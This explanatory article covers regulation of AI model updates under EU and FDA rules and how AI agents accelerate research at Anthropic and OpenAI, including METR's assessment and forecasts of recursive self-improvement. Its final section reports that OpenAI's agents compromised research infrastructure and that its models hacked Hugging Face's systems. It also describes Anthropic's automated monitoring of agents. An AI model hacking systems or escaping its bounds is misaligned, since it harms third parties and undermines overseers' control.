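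Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, another company becomes a provider if it modifies the model using more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, the threshold is 10²⁴. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³, or a third of 10²⁵ for models in the Act's highest-risk category. The new provider's duties are limited to its modification.

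Most fine-tuning uses far less computation than this threshold, but Cursor's may exceed it. The company said that Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computation as the original model, which is nine times the threshold. Whether that makes Cursor a provider also depends on whether a model specialised for coding counts as general-purpose.

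Computation is a rough measure of how much a model has changed. An edit that stops a model from refusing harmful requests takes almost no computation, so the person who made it would not become the provider under the one-third rule, even though the edit could affect safety more than months of extra training.

### What is forbidden and what is expensive

Both the US device rules and the AI Act allow software to keep learning after release within limits that the maker has defined and tested, and both make someone responsible for the result. A US maker breaks the law if it releases a significant change that is neither authorised nor covered by its plan. In the EU, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

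These rules also don't explain why general assistants have frozen weights, since an ordinary chatbot is neither a medical device nor a high-risk system. Developers freeze the weights mainly because of cost and testing.

For medical devices, however, the cost of compliance can be a strong reason not to update. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that makers in the EU often sell static models because new assessments are expensive. The reform would add change plans to EU device law, but only for changes the maker can foresee when it applies. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, review could delay improvements that would help patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes a similar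 argument on behalf of businesses that include device makers, though it says rules could be badly calibrated "in either direction."

Freezing a device's software also has risks, because a static model can become less accurate as patients, treatments and equipment change. Suppose software checks 10,000 patients with a disease each year and misses 5% of them, and an update would cut this to 4%. Delaying the update by six months for a review would lead to 50 more missed diagnoses.

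The counterargument is that an untested update can harm patients more than a delay. If an update instead raised the share of missed cases from 5% to 10%, it would cause about 42 extra missed diagnoses in a month and 250 in six months. Devices that the FDA has authorised can also have faults. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, of which 60 were involved in 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures support careful testing, but they don't show whether updates caused the faults or could have fixed them sooner.

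The harm a bad update does depends largely on how soon someone notices it. According to *AEGIS*, FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that is not a reportable event. So no one may notice when a locked device becomes outdated or a learning device slowly gets worse. To detect either problem, someone has to keep comparing the software's results with confirmed diagnoses. In its guidance, FDA asks makers with change plans how they will monitor their devices after release and whether they can restore an earlier version if an update goes wrong.

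## Anthropic and OpenAI: AI systems that help build their successors

People still decide when to update general assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, but they do a shrinking share of the work behind each update. Most of this change comes from AI agents that write code, run experiments and look for bugs when a researcher asks them to, and little of it comes from evolution or metalearning. Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI work on the software and experiments that produce the next model's weights, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrote only their own scaffolds.

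### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the measure, called the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. These four levels show the range:

| Level | How the work is divided |
|---|---|
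| AL0 | People do everything |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, tests a solution and deploys it, with no person involved |

If a training run keeps crashing, a researcher at AL3 might ask Claude to check one batch of data, read the result and then ask for the next check. At AL4, she would ask Claude to find and fix the fault, and she would then review the fix. At AL5, Claude would notice the crash and fix the fault before anyone asked.

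Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. About two-thirds of the work was still collaboration under close direction (AL3), and over 90% was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings by judging records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-made work carries risk and that there is no standard method. A model that overestimated Claude's part in a project would inflate the index. Independent experts could test for this by rating a sample of the same records.

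About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, too many for people to watch closely. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people other than the researchers who assigned the work.

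### OpenAI's "research intern"

Eleven days before Anthropic released its index, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern." OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher, also supervised by humans, by March 2028.

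The announcement includes figures on how much OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used over $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked.

Running time is a poor measure of what the agents achieved, since an agent can work for eight hours on a bad idea. OpenAI's success rates are more informative. It used an AI classifier to assess tasks that researchers had given to agents, and the success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

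Suppose agents succeed at 60 of 100 such tasks but need human help with 33 of those 60. Their success rate would be 60%, but without help it might have been only 27%. The people who helped may also have done the hardest part of the work, such as noticing that an experiment was testing the wrong thing.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Research may not have sped up as much, because researchers also have to choose ideas, wait for experiments and interpret results.

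The overall speedup depends on how much of the job the faster part takes up. If coding takes 60% of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job takes 0.4 + 0.6/8 = 47.5% as long, so she works about 2.1 times as fast. If coding takes only 30% of her time, she works less than 1.4 times as fast. Amdahl's law describes this limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has run into it because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

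Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, applied standard economic models to the extra code and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that a line of code is as useful and concise as before, which may not be true when an agent writes it. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Even a large gain for each researcher produces a smaller gain for the whole company. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before METR studied Anthropic, estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. New algorithms also require computing power for experiments, and better models also come from larger training runs and more data. An agent that writes code faster doesn't directly add to any of these.

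### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR obtained much better evidence when Anthropic gave it access to internal data. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The team also examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of the computation used in training.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence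 interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

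The figure of 1.9 depends on how METR calculates it. Lorica notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that progress during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 12 points a year instead of 10, a rise of 19 would be about 1.6 times as fast.

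The benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, and these are the easiest tasks to train a model on with reinforcement learning. A model's scores might therefore improve faster than its ability to judge a research proposal.

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect in informal Slack polls, where users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. A researcher who makes twelve charts in the time one used to take has produced twelve times as much, but may learn little from the other eleven. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

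The public can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this drawback but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

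### Has AI alone doubled the pace?

Anthropic had concluded in September that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in its rate of progress. METR's central figures are consistent with this. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast, which is less than double. But at the top of METR's confidence interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives 2.44, so the data don't rule out a doubling.

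The estimates have also risen as more data became available. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi compares METR's figure with those in Anthropic's system cards, which describe each model's tests. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models, so the difference doesn't measure how much research sped up between the two reports.

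Whether Anthropic has crossed one of its own safety thresholds is disputed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who described this as her own reading, thinks Anthropic has also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

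### When a speedup feeds on itself

An intelligence explosion requires better models to keep speeding up research. If AI doubles the speed of research and the speedup stays at two, a company makes two years of progress every year, but its pace stops increasing.

Suppose a new model raises research productivity by 1%, as large a gain as AlphaEvolve's saving in Gemini's training time, and each later gain is r times the one before. The table adds up the gains:

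| r | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 1.1 | 15.9% | 57.3% |

Progress levels off if successive gains shrink but not if they grow, and it is hard to tell early on which is happening. After only two gains, a company would have to distinguish 1% followed by 0.5% from 1% followed by 1.1%, and the errors in its measurements of overall progress are many times larger than that difference.

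Better models can do more research, which raises r, but researchers tend to use up the easier improvements first, which lowers it. Suppose each improvement makes research 10% faster. If the next improvement requires 5% more work than the last, it takes about 5% less time (1.05/1.1 ≈ 0.95), but if it requires 20% more work, it takes about 9% longer.

METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

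A period of rapid progress can also come from one new technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether straight lines or accelerating curves better predicted later results on four measures of ability. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three, which it attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If a technique adds 9 points once to a score that normally rises by 10 a year, the score rises by 19 that year, then by 10 again the next. METR's data cover only about a year since the change, still too little to fully distinguish a lasting increase in the pace from a few large jumps.

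Thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast that Claude could lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. Such forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. If the share of work that Claude "leads" keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 51% in February 2027. If it follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve through 1% and 26%, it will reach about 92% by then. Neither curve can be used to predict when human supervision will become unnecessary, because even 100% at AL4 would leave a person supervising every task.

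### Priorities, computing power and the decision to stop

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to train a larger model, release it or stop. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that its coding agents generate. This is consistent with OpenAI's account but is weak evidence for it, because an important decision, such as to use a different dataset, can take fewer words than the code that carries it out. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, likewise acknowledges that people supply the goals and that Claude still has large gaps in choosing them.

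People also decide how to divide the computing power. In one week of July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computation for safety work. The share was about 12% for research driven by AI. Anthropic cautions that some safety research needs many hours of human work but little computation, so the percentages don't fully measure its safety effort.

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is an example of a developer deciding to stop some of its training. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored it with more restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, because its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. During those two weeks, engineers strengthened the training environments and expanded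 monitoring. Other research continued, and some of the training during this period tested the new safeguards.

On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and required researchers to run it in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. That increase replaced about 85% of what Astra-class models had lost, so by these figures the total computing power for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2%.

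In its September account of this work, OpenAI promised to slow or stop developing or releasing any system that it finds it can't sufficiently safeguard. It also argued that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for the industry to slow down, while METR was inside his company measuring how much it had sped up. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has promised outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own employees have. The evaluators could tell the public when progress speeds up or a safeguard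 fails, but the company would still decide whether to stop.
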